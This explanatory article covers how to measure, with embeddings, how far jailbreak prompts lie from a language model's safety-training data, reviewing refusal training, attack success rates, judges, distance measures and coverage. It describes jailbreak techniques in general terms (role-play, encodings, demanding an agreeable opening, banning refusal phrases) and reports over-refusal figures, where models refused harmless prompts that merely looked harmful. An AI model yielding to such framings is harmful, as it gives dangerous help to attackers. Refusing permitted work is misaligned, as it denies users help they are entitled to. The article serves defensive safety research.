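# Measuring how far attack prompts lie from a model's safety training data with embeddings

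## What is being compared, and why might the distance matter?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, some of which explains how to do harm. Developers therefore train models further to decline requests for such material. The prompts they use in this training and the responses they want make up a model's safety corpus. Attackers look for wordings that get an answer anyway, and these often look little like the corpus.

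To compare attack prompts with a model's safety training prompts, a researcher uses a neural network to turn each prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researcher then measures how far the attack embeddings lie from the training embeddings. This distance might matter because of a guess about how models learn to refuse, which is that refusal carries over to prompts that resemble the training examples and weakens as the resemblance fades.

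### How developers train refusal

Safety training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on prompts paired with the responses it should give, which makes those responses more probable. For a harmful request, the response is a refusal. Preference training then uses comparisons. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes each comparison as a prompt, two model responses and a crowdworker's label for the better one. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues fitted a separate preference model to such labels and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation is a simpler method that trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate preference model.

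Publicly available safety datasets vary considerably in content. For Anthropic-HH, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke a model into harmful replies and, at each turn, to pick the more harmful of two responses. The core set has 42,000 of these comparisons, along with 44,000 about helpfulness. A conversation typically yields about four comparisons, so many of the "prompts" come from the middle of a dialogue.

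The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) has 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-answer pairs, with labels for 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. It also has 166,800 preference comparisons. Language models wrote more than three quarters of the prompts.

The third corpus, WildJailbreak, comes from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) and contains disguised requests as well as direct ones. Its 262,000 prompt-response pairs fall into four groups: 50,050 direct harmful requests, 50,050 harmless requests that resemble them, 82,728 disguised harmful requests, and 78,706 harmless prompts in the same kind of disguise. The harmless groups are meant to prevent over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, a model trained on only the harmful groups refused 54.4% of the harmless disguised prompts, while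 a model trained on all four groups refused 1.6%.

The same team used GPT-4 to count the tricks in each source and found 1.77 per prompt in a sample of Anthropic-HH and 6.26 per prompt in jailbreaks from the logs of real chatbot users. The comparison is somewhat skewed because the team kept only user prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. Still, it gives a first idea of what a corpus like Anthropic-HH might be missing.

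### Jailbreaks and the attack success rate

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a prompt P that the model would refuse, by submitting a modified prompt P′. The modification may be a role-play, a translation, an encoding, a persuasive story or a string of characters that a search algorithm found. A method's attack distribution is the range of prompts it produces.

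Researchers score attacks by the attack success rate, or ASR. In the form that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write down, a judge J looks at up to K responses to each of n harmful requests:

$$\text{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{\text{number of requests for which } J \text{ accepts at least one of up to } K \text{ responses}}{n}$$

Both subscripts, the number of tries and the judge, can change the result completely. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, 90 tries give about a 60% chance of at least one success, though the attack is no better. Nguyen and colleagues compared two judges on attacks that translate a request into a less common language, run against three small open-weight models. A keyword judge, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave an ASR of 96.0%. A language model that scored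 the same attacks for specific and convincing harmful content gave 2.7%. The team also read 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

Model judges are better than keywords, but some are more accurate than others. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on a set of responses that contained no outright refusals. The best judge agreed with the humans 95.2% of the time. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark agreed 85.5% of the time, and the humans labeled as failures about a third of the responses it counted as successes.

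These judging errors could bias a study of distance. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that a judge's error rate can differ between attacks, since nonsense strings may confuse a model into rambling replies that some judges count as harmful. Nonsense strings are presumably very far from anything in a safety corpus. A judge with this fault could make distant attacks look more successful even if the model refused them as reliably as close ones.

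### What an embedding is

An embedding is a vector, often with hundreds or thousands of entries, that a neural network called an encoder assigns to a text. Ideally, texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

Studies differ in which encoder they use. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate model built for comparing texts. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's internal activations, taking the vector at the prompt's last token (a word or piece of a word) in the tenth layer. Two prompts that are close under one encoder may be far apart under the other. Addepalli and colleagues also warn that an adversary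 could write prompts that stay close in embedding space but differ greatly in meaning.

### The hypothesis and where it came from

Liu and colleagues hypothesise that attackers write instructions whose distribution differs from that of safety training data, and that models fail to recognise these instructions as malicious. Their method, IMAGINE, generates synthetic prompts to fill this gap.

The idea goes back at least to Wei and colleagues, who called it mismatched generalization. Pre-training, the first stage of a model's training, uses far more varied text than safety training does, so the model learns abilities, such as reading encoded text, that no refusal example covers. A harmful request that uses one of these abilities is out-of-distribution for the safety data (unlike any prompt in it), but the model can still follow it.

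Their evidence came from testing the leading models of early 2023 on 32 harmful prompts. GPT-4 answered 3% of the prompts when asked directly and 34% when they were disguised with a common encoding. Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, resisted every role-play attack, but at least one other attack worked for each of the 32 prompts. This is roughly what one would expect if safety training gives little protection beyond the kinds of prompts it covers.

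GPT-3.5, a weaker model, answered only 3% of the encoded prompts, and 91% of its responses were unclear, because it mostly could not read the encoding. Distance from the safety data is therefore not enough for an attack to succeed. The prompt also has to stay within the model's abilities, so ASR might well rise with distance and then fall.

*WildTeaming at Scale* offers a more controlled test because the researchers chose the safety data themselves. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model without safety examples, disguised harmful requests succeeded 71.0% of the time. Adding direct requests, both harmful and harmless, to the training data lowered the rate only to 57.5%, while adding all four groups of WildJailbreak lowered it to 1.7%. But the test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts, so they were close to the training data by construction. Prompts from an older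 collection of human-written jailbreaks succeeded against the fully trained model 14.0% of the time. Greater distance from the training data could explain the higher rate, but the older prompts may simply have been harder.

Closeness does not guarantee refusal either. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, 50 harmful requests in their original wording, 100 times each. For half of the requests, the model judge rated at least one response as harmful. Plain requests like these are about as close to a typical safety corpus as a prompt can get. Models can also handle distant prompts safely. *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* reports that models with refusal training do much better on unfamiliar jailbreaks when only the best of several responses counts. The paper concludes that the models have the relevant safety knowledge but that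 refusal training fails to bring it out consistently. If so, distance makes refusal less reliable but still possible.

Developers have also changed how they train models since 2023. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching a model the text of the safety policy, where earlier methods left it to infer the rules from labelled examples, and reports strong generalisation to safety scenarios unlike those in training. For GPT-5, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, based the reward on whether the model's output was safe and helpful, rather than on whether it correctly refused the prompt. One of their reasons was that an earlier model had refused a technical question when it was worded suspiciously but answered it when it was worded neutrally. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its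 cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rates in *Jailbroken* are therefore out of date, but it is less clear whether the mechanism it describes is too. A model that attends to what its answer would contain should depend less on how familiar the prompt looks, but this prediction still needs to be tested.

### The other cause of jailbreaks

Wei and colleagues proposed a second cause, competing objectives, which distance does not measure. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can make these aims conflict. In one family of attacks, the attacker asks the model to begin its reply agreeably, after which a refusal would be an odd continuation. In another, the attacker sets style rules that exclude the usual refusal phrases.

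Their control experiments show why an embedding might miss this. GPT-4 answered 22% of the harmful prompts when the attack asked for an agreeable opening, but 6% when it asked for a bare greeting. Rules against refusal phrases worked on 25% of prompts, and the opposite rules worked on none. With 32 prompts, the differences are only five and eight cases, so their exact sizes mean little. Each attack shares most of its wording with its control, so many encoders would probably place the two close together. Distance from the safety corpus therefore seems unlikely to capture why the attacks worked more often than their controls.

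In practice, a single attack can involve both causes. The strongest attack in the study combined an agreeable opening, rules against refusal and an encoding, among other things, and worked on 94% of the prompts with GPT-4. When an attack like that succeeds and also lies far from the corpus, the distance may explain only part of its success, or none of it.

### What "far" could mean

Addepalli and colleagues drew a diagram of text as nested regions. The safety data's prompts are at the centre, surrounded by text close to them. The next region is natural text, for which they use the pre-training data as a proxy. It is followed by all meaningful text, and the outermost region is all text, including gibberish. They add that the safety data may not lie wholly within natural text, which seems right because people or models wrote the prompts specifically for safety training.

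A string of random-looking characters is far from the safety data because nobody writes like that. An elaborate role-play is grammatical and meaningful, but it can also be far away because people write such things mainly to break a model. An ordinary question can be far away too if nobody thought to include anything like it, and Addepalli and colleagues set out to test such questions. These cases need different remedies, since a filter for improbable text catches the gibberish but not the ordinary question. A single distance is not enough to tell which case applies.

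The diagram is a sketch, and nobody has measured its borders. Encoded text is hard to place in it. Models learn to read encodings from their pre-training data, so encoded text counts as natural text under the proxy, though most people wouldn't call it that.

### Three separate questions

The hypothesis raises three questions that are easy to confuse. First, is there a coverage gap, meaning a region of embedding space that contains attack prompts but few or no prompts from the safety corpus? Second, does adding training prompts in that gap make the model refuse more attacks? Third, does a prompt's distance from the safety corpus predict whether the model will fail to refuse it?

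A gap in the safety training data might do no harm, because refusal may generalise across it. Filling the gap might also help for reasons unrelated to its location, such as the amount of data added or the quality of the new responses. The WildJailbreak team trained a model on a mixture of older public safety data that included Anthropic-HH, and direct harmful requests then succeeded 66.0% of the time, compared with 59.1% for a model with no safety data. The team suspected that the "preferred" responses in the older data were better than the alternatives but often not good in themselves. Distances between prompts don't measure the quality of the responses. Testing whether distance predicts attack success also requires prompts that differ in little besides distance, with the same judge and the same number of tries.

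### The missing corpora

All three questions assume that the researcher has the safety corpus, but outsiders do not have it for the most widely used models. *WildTeaming at Scale* noted in 2024 that safety training data were closed for all frontier models, including those with public weights. Public disclosures since then have been very general. OpenAI's summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content under the EU AI Act describes the text as a multilingual mixture of "more than 10 trillion tokens", filtered for quality and safety, which is not enough information to compute a distance.

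Outside studies therefore use public datasets as stand-ins. Liu and colleagues trained open-weight models on 3,000 examples at a time from corpora such as Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, so they knew exactly what data that stage used. But the developers had already post-trained these models on data that Liu and colleagues did not have. That data may already cover what looks like a gap in Anthropic-HH. The WildJailbreak team avoided most of this problem by starting from a model without safety training, but the model was small and few people use it.

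Researchers can only guess what is in a closed model's safety training data. Addepalli and colleagues found that some newer models, including GPT-4o, refused nearly all of the study's original harmful questions, and suggested that those questions were possibly in the training data. They may be right, but they infer closeness from refusal, and a study testing whether closeness causes refusal cannot start by assuming that it does.

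## How is the distance between attacks and safety data calculated?

To calculate the distance between a collection of attack prompts and a safety corpus, or a public stand-in for that corpus, a researcher must choose an encoder, a formula for comparing two vectors, and a way to combine thousands of comparisons into one number. Studies make these choices differently, and sensible choices can lead to different answers about which of two attacks is farther from the corpus.

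### Sentence encoders

A sentence encoder is a fairly small network trained to compare texts. It typically computes a vector for each token and averages them, and many encoders then rescale the average to length 1. Two popular encoders are MiniLM, whose usual version produces vectors of 384 numbers, and MPNet, whose vectors have 768. The library Sentence Transformers distributes both. In an example from its *Computing Embeddings* page, MiniLM gives a sentence about lovely weather a cosine similarity of 0.67 with one about sunshine and 0.10 with one about driving to a stadium. Addepalli and colleagues also mention Gecko, a text encoder from Google.

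The information an encoder keeps in an embedding depends on how it was trained. According to its model card, Sentence Transformers' *all-mpnet-base-v2*, a version of MPNet, was trained on more than a billion pairs of related texts, such as a question and its answer or a paper's title and its abstract. Given one text from a pair, the model had to pick out the other from a set of random texts, using cosine similarity as the score. This should make it good at recognising a shared topic. But nothing in the task requires it to separate a harmful request from a harmless one about the same topic, so their embeddings may be close together.

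Sentence encoders also cut off long prompts. By default, MiniLM uses only the first 256 tokens and MPNet the first 384, and MPNet's developers trained it on texts of at most 128 tokens. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, compared prompts in five safety datasets. The median prompt was 55 to 136 characters long in three of them and more than 700 in the other two, and some prompts were longer than 2,500. At roughly four characters per token, a 2,500-character prompt has about 600 tokens, so MiniLM cuts off more than half of it.

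This cut-off is a serious problem for jailbreaks because a harmful request placed after a long fictional set-up may have no effect on the embedding. Two attacks with the same set-up and different requests would then get identical vectors, and the researcher would be measuring only how far the set-up lies from the corpus. The cut-off can also depend on how the researcher loads the encoder. In *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, Hugging Face user luciancap001 reported that MiniLM's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) let through twice as many tokens as the model card stated. The researcher could instead split a long prompt into pieces and embed each one, but would then have to decide how to combine the embeddings.

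### A language model's activations

Language models accept much longer prompts, so using their activations mostly avoids the cut-off. In a GPT-style model, the vector at each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so researchers usually take the last token's vector, the only one that can reflect the whole prompt. Liu and colleagues use Qwen2.5-7B-Base, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rather than the older and smaller language models BERT and RoBERTa, because disguised requests are long and complicated.

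The last token's vector contains the information the model uses to predict the next token. This may well include the prompt's language, format and final few words, as well as the request itself. Two prompts that make the same request but end differently could therefore be farther apart than their meanings suggest.

The researcher also has to choose a layer. Liu and colleagues use the tenth, while *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues, 2025) uses the second-to-last to select general training data. These layers may give different neighbours, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either without testing.

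The distance also depends on which model's activations are used. Liu and colleagues tested their method on two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but computed all the embeddings with the Qwen base model. Even for the Llama models, the distance therefore measures how unusual a prompt is in the Qwen base model's embeddings.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Activations are hard to interpret because a single number usually has a part in representing many different things. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. In the notation of *Mood Matters* (2026), for an activation $x$ with $n$ entries,

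$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation produces the list of features $f(x)$, which is much longer than $n$, and the second rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original activation. The function $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Researchers train the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ so that the approximation is close and most features are zero. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for Alibaba's models, rewrites the 4,096 numbers of a Qwen3-8B activation as about 65,000 features and keeps the 50 or 100 most active.

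A researcher can then describe a prompt by the set of features it activates. Many features have a recognisable meaning, which another language model can summarise from the texts that activate them most. If the safety corpus never activates a feature, the researcher can read the feature's description to see what the corpus is missing, which they can't learn from a distance between sentence embeddings alone.

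However, the features are less reliable than their descriptions suggest. *Mood Matters* notes that not every feature is interpretable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on 5 million tokens recovered much of the behaviour of one trained on 500 million, including how well it reconstructed activations, but the features became reliably reproducible only with more data. Two SAEs that work about equally well could therefore give different lists of what a corpus lacks.

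The list also depends on the model. *Less is Enough* (2026) compared three models on detecting toxic text. Mistral-7B-Instruct activated the most relevant features, while Qwen2-7B-Instruct activated the fewest explicitly toxic ones, which the paper attributes to Qwen2's stronger safety training. That is plausible, but differences between the models' SAEs might also contribute.

### Comparing two vectors

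For two vectors $x$ and $y$, the most common measures are

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}, \qquad d_E(x,y) = \lVert x-y\rVert, \qquad d_M(x,y) = \sqrt{(x-y)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-y)}$$

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embedding vectors and ignores their lengths. Researchers usually turn it into a distance by subtracting it from 1. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the vectors. Mahalanobis distance uses the covariance matrix of the data to give less weight to differences in directions where the data vary a lot.

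If all vectors have length 1, cosine and Euclidean distance are nearly interchangeable. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) proves that the squared Euclidean distance is then $2(1-\cos(x,y))$, so both measures give the same nearest neighbours. However, not every encoder produces vectors of length 1. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* lists some encoders tuned for the dot product, which depends on length. IMAGINE, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses cosine in one part of its training objective and squared Euclidean distance in others. On raw activations, the two measures can give different results.

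Mahalanobis distance needs a lot of data. MPNet's vectors have 768 numbers each, so the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has 295,296 distinct entries to estimate. If the corpus has fewer prompts than each vector has numbers, $\Sigma$ has no inverse and the distance can't be computed. For example, 3,000 prompts would be too few for Qwen3-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers. A standard fix is to add a small constant to each entry on the matrix's diagonal, but the distance then depends on the constant.

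### Can cosine similarity be arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) argue in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that cosine similarity can be arbitrary for some learned embeddings. They study a recommender model that assigns a vector to each user and each item and predicts the user's interest from the dot product of the two. Tripling the first entry of every item vector and dividing the first entry of every user vector by three leaves all the dot products and predictions the same, but it can change the cosine similarity between two items.

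The angles between items do change, though. The item vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Tripling their first entries gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a similarity of 0.8, and tripling their second entries instead gives −0.8. If the training objective depends only on the dot products, all of these versions score equally well on it. Steck and colleagues derive a version in which every item has a similarity of exactly 0 with every other item.

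The proof by Steck and colleagues covers linear models trained with one of two common penalties on large values. The other penalty, which applies to user and item vectors separately, gives unique similarities, though not necessarily good ones. They expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, but do not show this. Their suggested remedies include training the model on cosine similarity.

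Bouhsine replies that many text encoders already do this. If the training objective uses cosine similarity, as MPNet's does, then changing the angles changes the objective, so the similarities are no longer arbitrary. This seems right for encoders like MPNet. Bouhsine also makes the more general claim that forcing the item vectors to have length 1 during training is enough, but the proof has a gap. Scaled to length 1, the item vectors in the example above are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which have a similarity of 0. Rescaling their entries can give (0.89, 0.45) and (0.89, −0.45), which still have length 1 but a similarity of 0.6. With many varied vectors, such a rescaling is unlikely to keep every length at 1, so the gap probably matters little in practice.

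Bouhsine concedes that rescaling vectors to length 1 after training does not fix the problem. This applies to a language model's activations, because developers train the model to predict text, not to arrange its activations by angle. The warning therefore applies more to measurements like those of Liu and colleagues than to those made with MPNet.

In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders, using seven datasets of sentence pairs with known labels. On ten of the encoders, the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with the labels by only 0.001 on average. On the other nine, mostly plain language models, the best alternative improved it by 0.055, from a low starting point of 0.324.

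Embeddings from the nine encoders vary mostly along a few directions, a property called anisotropy. The most extreme case is GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One of the 768 entries in its embeddings holds 41% of the variance, and two random sentences have an average cosine similarity of 0.996. A similarity of 0.9 between an attack and a safety prompt would therefore mean very little with GPT-2, though with MiniLM it would mean the two were close.

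Parupudi suggests checking what share of the total variance lies in the single most variable entry, and treats more than 1% as a sign of trouble. If the share is high, one can compare the rank order of the entries instead of their values, or remove the dominant directions before taking the cosine. Removing the top ten directions raised the correlation on the nine encoders from 0.324 to 0.417, while removing ten random directions changed little. Switching to Euclidean distance did not help.

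Cosine did worse than the alternatives on several models, including Qwen2.5-7B, which is a reason for caution about IMAGINE's distances, though the tenth layer would need to be tested separately. Parupudi's texts were also short and mostly English, unlike many jailbreaks. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that cosine on BERT embeddings underestimates the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgments. It is unclear how far this applies to whole prompts.

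### Comparing one prompt with the corpus

The next step is to get from pairs of prompts to the distance between one attack and a whole corpus. The usual choice is the nearest-neighbour distance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, used it to ask whether image classifiers are easier to fool on pictures far from their training data. For an attack $a$, a safety corpus $S$ and an encoder $h$,

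$$D_k(a, S) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert h(a) - h(s_{(i)}) \rVert$$

where $s_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th closest safety prompt to $a$. One can put any other distance in place of the Euclidean one. Zhang and colleagues first considered estimating how densely the training data fill each region, but found that this worked poorly with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

A simpler method is to measure the distance from the attack to the centroid, which is the average of all the safety embeddings. The two methods can give opposite answers. Suppose embeddings have only two entries and the corpus has four prompts, at (0, 0), (0, 2), (10, 0) and (10, 2). The prompts form two pairs, far apart, which might be requests about weapons and requests about fraud. Two attacks, P and Q, lie at (5, 1) and (0, 1).

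The centroid of the corpus is (5, 1), which is also where P is, so the centroid distance is 0 for P and 5 for Q. But P's nearest safety prompt is $\sqrt{5^2+1^2} \approx 5.10$ away, while Q has two safety prompts at a distance of 1. If refusal carries over to similar prompts, we should expect the model to refuse Q rather than P, even though centroid distance makes P look much better covered. Real safety corpora contain many separate topics, so their centroids may well lie where there are no prompts.

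A weakness of the nearest-neighbour distance is that it depends on the choice of $k$. In the example, Q is nearer than P for $k$ = 1, 2 or 3. With $k = 4$ the average includes the whole corpus, and P is nearer, at 5.10 against 5.52 for Q. A $k$ larger than the typical group of similar prompts brings back the problem with the centroid, while a very small $k$ lets one stray or mislabelled prompt make an attack look covered. Zhang and colleagues found that their results did not depend much on $k$, but they worked with images, so a study of prompts should check this again.

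Mahalanobis distance also changes the comparison. The corpus varies much more from left to right (variance 25) than up and down (variance 1), so horizontal distances count for less. P is then 1.41 from its nearest neighbour and Q is 1 from its own. P is still farther away, but most of the difference is gone. This is an improvement if the large horizontal variation is irrelevant to refusal, but the covariance matrix can't be used to determine that. If the variation separates weapons from fraud, we would presumably want to keep it.

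### Comparing two whole sets

A researcher may also want one number for an entire attack distribution. The crudest is the distance between the centroid of the attacks and the centroid of the corpus. The Fréchet distance, which researchers often use to compare generated images with real ones, also takes account of how the sets spread out. With means $\mu_A, \mu_S$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_A, \Sigma_S$, its square is

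$$d_F^2 = \lVert \mu_A - \mu_S \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_A + \Sigma_S - 2(\Sigma_A \Sigma_S)^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This is an exact distance between two bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds. Prompts in separate topics do not form such a cloud, and the formula ignores any structure beyond the mean and covariance.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, can pick up that structure. It compares how similar prompts are within each set with how similar they are across the sets:

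$$\text{MMD}^2 = \operatorname{avg}\, k(a,a') + \operatorname{avg}\, k(s,s') - 2\operatorname{avg}\, k(a,s)$$

The averages run over all pairs of attacks, all pairs of safety prompts, and all pairs with one of each. The function $k$ measures similarity. A common choice is $k(x,y) = \exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the points move apart. With this function and unlimited data, MMD is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. In practice, MMD depends heavily on the width $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is very large, MMD does little more than compare the centroids, and if it is very small, each prompt counts as similar only to itself.

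An example with the same safety corpus and four new attacks shows the difference. The attacks lie at about (12.07, 1), (−2.07, 1), (5, 2.41) and (5, −0.41), so they have exactly the same mean and covariance as the corpus.

| Measure | Attacks P and Q | Four new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between centroids | 2.5 | 0 |
| Squared Fréchet distance | 13.5 | 0 |
| Squared MMD, with σ = 2 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
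| Average distance to the nearest safety prompt | 3.05 | 3.66 |
| Share of attacks within 2 of a safety prompt | 50% | 0% |

The centroid and Fréchet distances between the new attacks and the corpus are both zero, although no attack is within a distance of 2 of any safety prompt. A value near zero on either measure therefore doesn't rule out coverage gaps.

Another method is to train a classifier to tell attacks from safety prompts and test it on prompts it has not seen. If the sets are the same size and the classifier is right only half the time, it has found no difference between them. High accuracy shows that the sets differ, but the difference may be as trivial as punctuation. Accuracy also cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot rank two attack methods that are both easy to recognise. *SafeInt* (2025) instead applies a classifier to a model's activations to check whether jailbreaks are classified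 the same way as plainly unsafe prompts. The paper adds that, with limited training data, the classifier's boundary may differ from the one the model uses.

### Coverage

The last row of the table is a measure of coverage. For a set of attacks $A$ and a radius $r$,

$$\text{Cov}_r(A,S) = \frac{\text{number of attacks in } A \text{ with a safety prompt within distance } r}{\text{number of attacks in } A}$$

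Addepalli and colleagues use a similar radius, in cosine distance, to decide which natural prompts are related to a single harmful question. Applying the radius to every prompt in the corpus gives the formula above. With $r = 2$, the formula counts Q as covered and P as uncovered. The result is easy to interpret, but it treats an attack just outside the radius the same as one far beyond it.

Another measure is the smallest radius that covers every prompt, which is 5.10 in the example with P and Q. Arabelly and colleagues describe k-center, a method that chooses training examples to keep this radius as small as possible. They warn that it is sensitive to outliers, since a single remote prompt can determine the result. An alternative, facility location, adds up each prompt's similarity to its closest chosen example, so a single outlier matters less. However, the total can be high even when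 a small group of attacks is uncovered.

SAE features need another formula, since they form a set. *Qwen-Scope* begins with a list $T$ of features that a language model has judged relevant to safety, and defines

$$\text{Cov}(S) = \frac{\text{number of features in } T \text{ that at least one prompt in } S \text{ activates}}{\text{number of features in } T}$$

The Qwen Team calls this coverage measure "intentionally coarse", because one weak activation in one prompt is enough to count a feature as covered. It also measures each feature separately. If some prompts in a corpus contain stories and others ask about poisons, the corpus covers both features even if no story asks about poisons. An attack that combines the two would activate no new feature, but it could still be far from every safety prompt.

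### The direction of the comparison

Swapping the two sets does not change the centroid distance, the Fréchet distance or MMD, but it generally changes the average nearest-neighbour distance and the coverage measures. For example, if Q were the only attack, every attack would have a safety prompt within a distance of 2, but only half of the safety prompts would have an attack within that distance. Finding what the corpus leaves out requires starting from the attacks and looking for nearby safety prompts. Starting from the safety prompts would show which parts of the corpus have none of these attacks nearby, and those parts may be useful against other attacks.

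*Qwen-Scope* gives a real example of this asymmetry. It measures the share of one test set's active SAE features that are also active in another. MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63% of the features found in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but GSM8K activates only 10% of the features found in MATH. The same formula could give the share of an attack set's features that a safety corpus also activates. However, larger collections activate more features, so a large corpus would score higher partly because of its size.

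The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how one probability distribution differs from another, also depends on which distribution it is computed from. Zhang and colleagues computed it from the training data to the test data, which gives the most weight to regions with plenty of training data and little test data. Someone looking for gaps in a safety corpus would want to compute it from the attacks to the training data instead.

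### What counts as far?

A researcher can't interpret a nearest-neighbour distance of 0.4 by itself, because typical distances vary between encoders. They also need to know how far apart safety prompts are. They can estimate this by splitting the safety corpus into two random halves and measuring the distance between them with the same formula. The halves differ only by chance, so repeating the split many times shows how large a distance chance alone produces.

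For single prompts, the researcher can keep one half of the safety prompts as the reference and measure how far each prompt in the other half, and each attack, is from it. An attack that is farther from the reference than 95% of the held-out safety prompts is unusual for this corpus. The 95% point is also a reasonable choice for the radius $r$. Using the same reference half for both measurements matters because nearest neighbours get closer as a corpus grows. The number of prompts on each side also matters, because small samples tend to make MMD and the Fréchet distance too large.

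This calibration does not work with a very small corpus. The three ways to split the example's four safety prompts into two pairs give distances of 0, 2 and 10 between the two pairs' centroids. The distance of 2.5 between the attacks and the corpus is within that range, so it is not unusual.

The baseline distance between two random halves of the safety data can also be too small. In Anthropic-HH, comparisons from the same conversation have prompts that share much of their text, and a random split would put parts of the same conversation in both halves. Safety prompts would then look closer together than they are, and attacks would look relatively farther away. Splitting by conversation avoids this. Even then, both halves come from the same source, so the distance to another safety corpus with similar requests could exceed the baseline just because its style differs. It would help to also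 measure the distance to a second safety corpus and to a set of harmless prompts.

### Why a plot is not enough

Many studies use t-SNE or UMAP to show embeddings as points on a flat map. Distances should not be read off such a map, because a flat map cannot preserve them in general. For example, 769 points can all be equally far from each other in 768 dimensions, but at most three can be on a plane. A flat map of those 769 points has to put some of them closer together than others, even though they are all equally far apart in the original space.

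t-SNE mainly tries to keep close neighbours together. It adjusts its idea of "close" to how crowded each point's surroundings are, so a tight group and a loose one can come out the same size. Points that are far apart have little influence on each other's placement, which means that the width of the gap between two groups says little. UMAP starts from a network of nearest neighbours and lays it out on the plane. Bennion and colleagues think it preserves the overall arrangement better than t-SNE, but they too note that it can distort distances and that reducing dimensions loses information.

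The settings also matter. Bennion and colleagues tried two encoders, two distance measures and several settings of both methods, and compared the results by speed and silhouette score, which is high when points are much closer to their own group than to the next one. The configuration they chose had a silhouette score of 0.470. Choosing settings this way is reasonable for sorting prompts into topics, but it favours maps with clear gaps between groups, and those gaps may be less clear in the original embeddings.

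Further calculations on the map do not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues computed their divergence after a t-SNE projection and called the result only "a rough characterization". Liu and colleagues judged closeness from a plot of the latent space (another name for embedding space), so the same caution applies to their finding. A plot is still a quick way to find groups of prompts worth reading, as long as the distances are calculated from the original vectors.

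## How can embeddings show what a safety corpus leaves out?

A coverage score measures the size of the gap between an attack distribution and a safety corpus, but to fill the gap, a developer also needs to know what the missing prompts would be about. Researchers have grouped prompts into clusters, counted the interpretable features that prompts activate, and borrowed coverage measures from software testing. Most of these studies compare safety datasets with each other, or a selection of prompts with the pool it came from, so a developer would have to adapt their methods to compare a corpus with attacks.

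### Clustering

The k-means algorithm sorts points into a chosen number of clusters, k. It assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. A cluster with many attacks and few safety prompts would be a coverage gap, and reading some of its prompts would show what the cluster is about.

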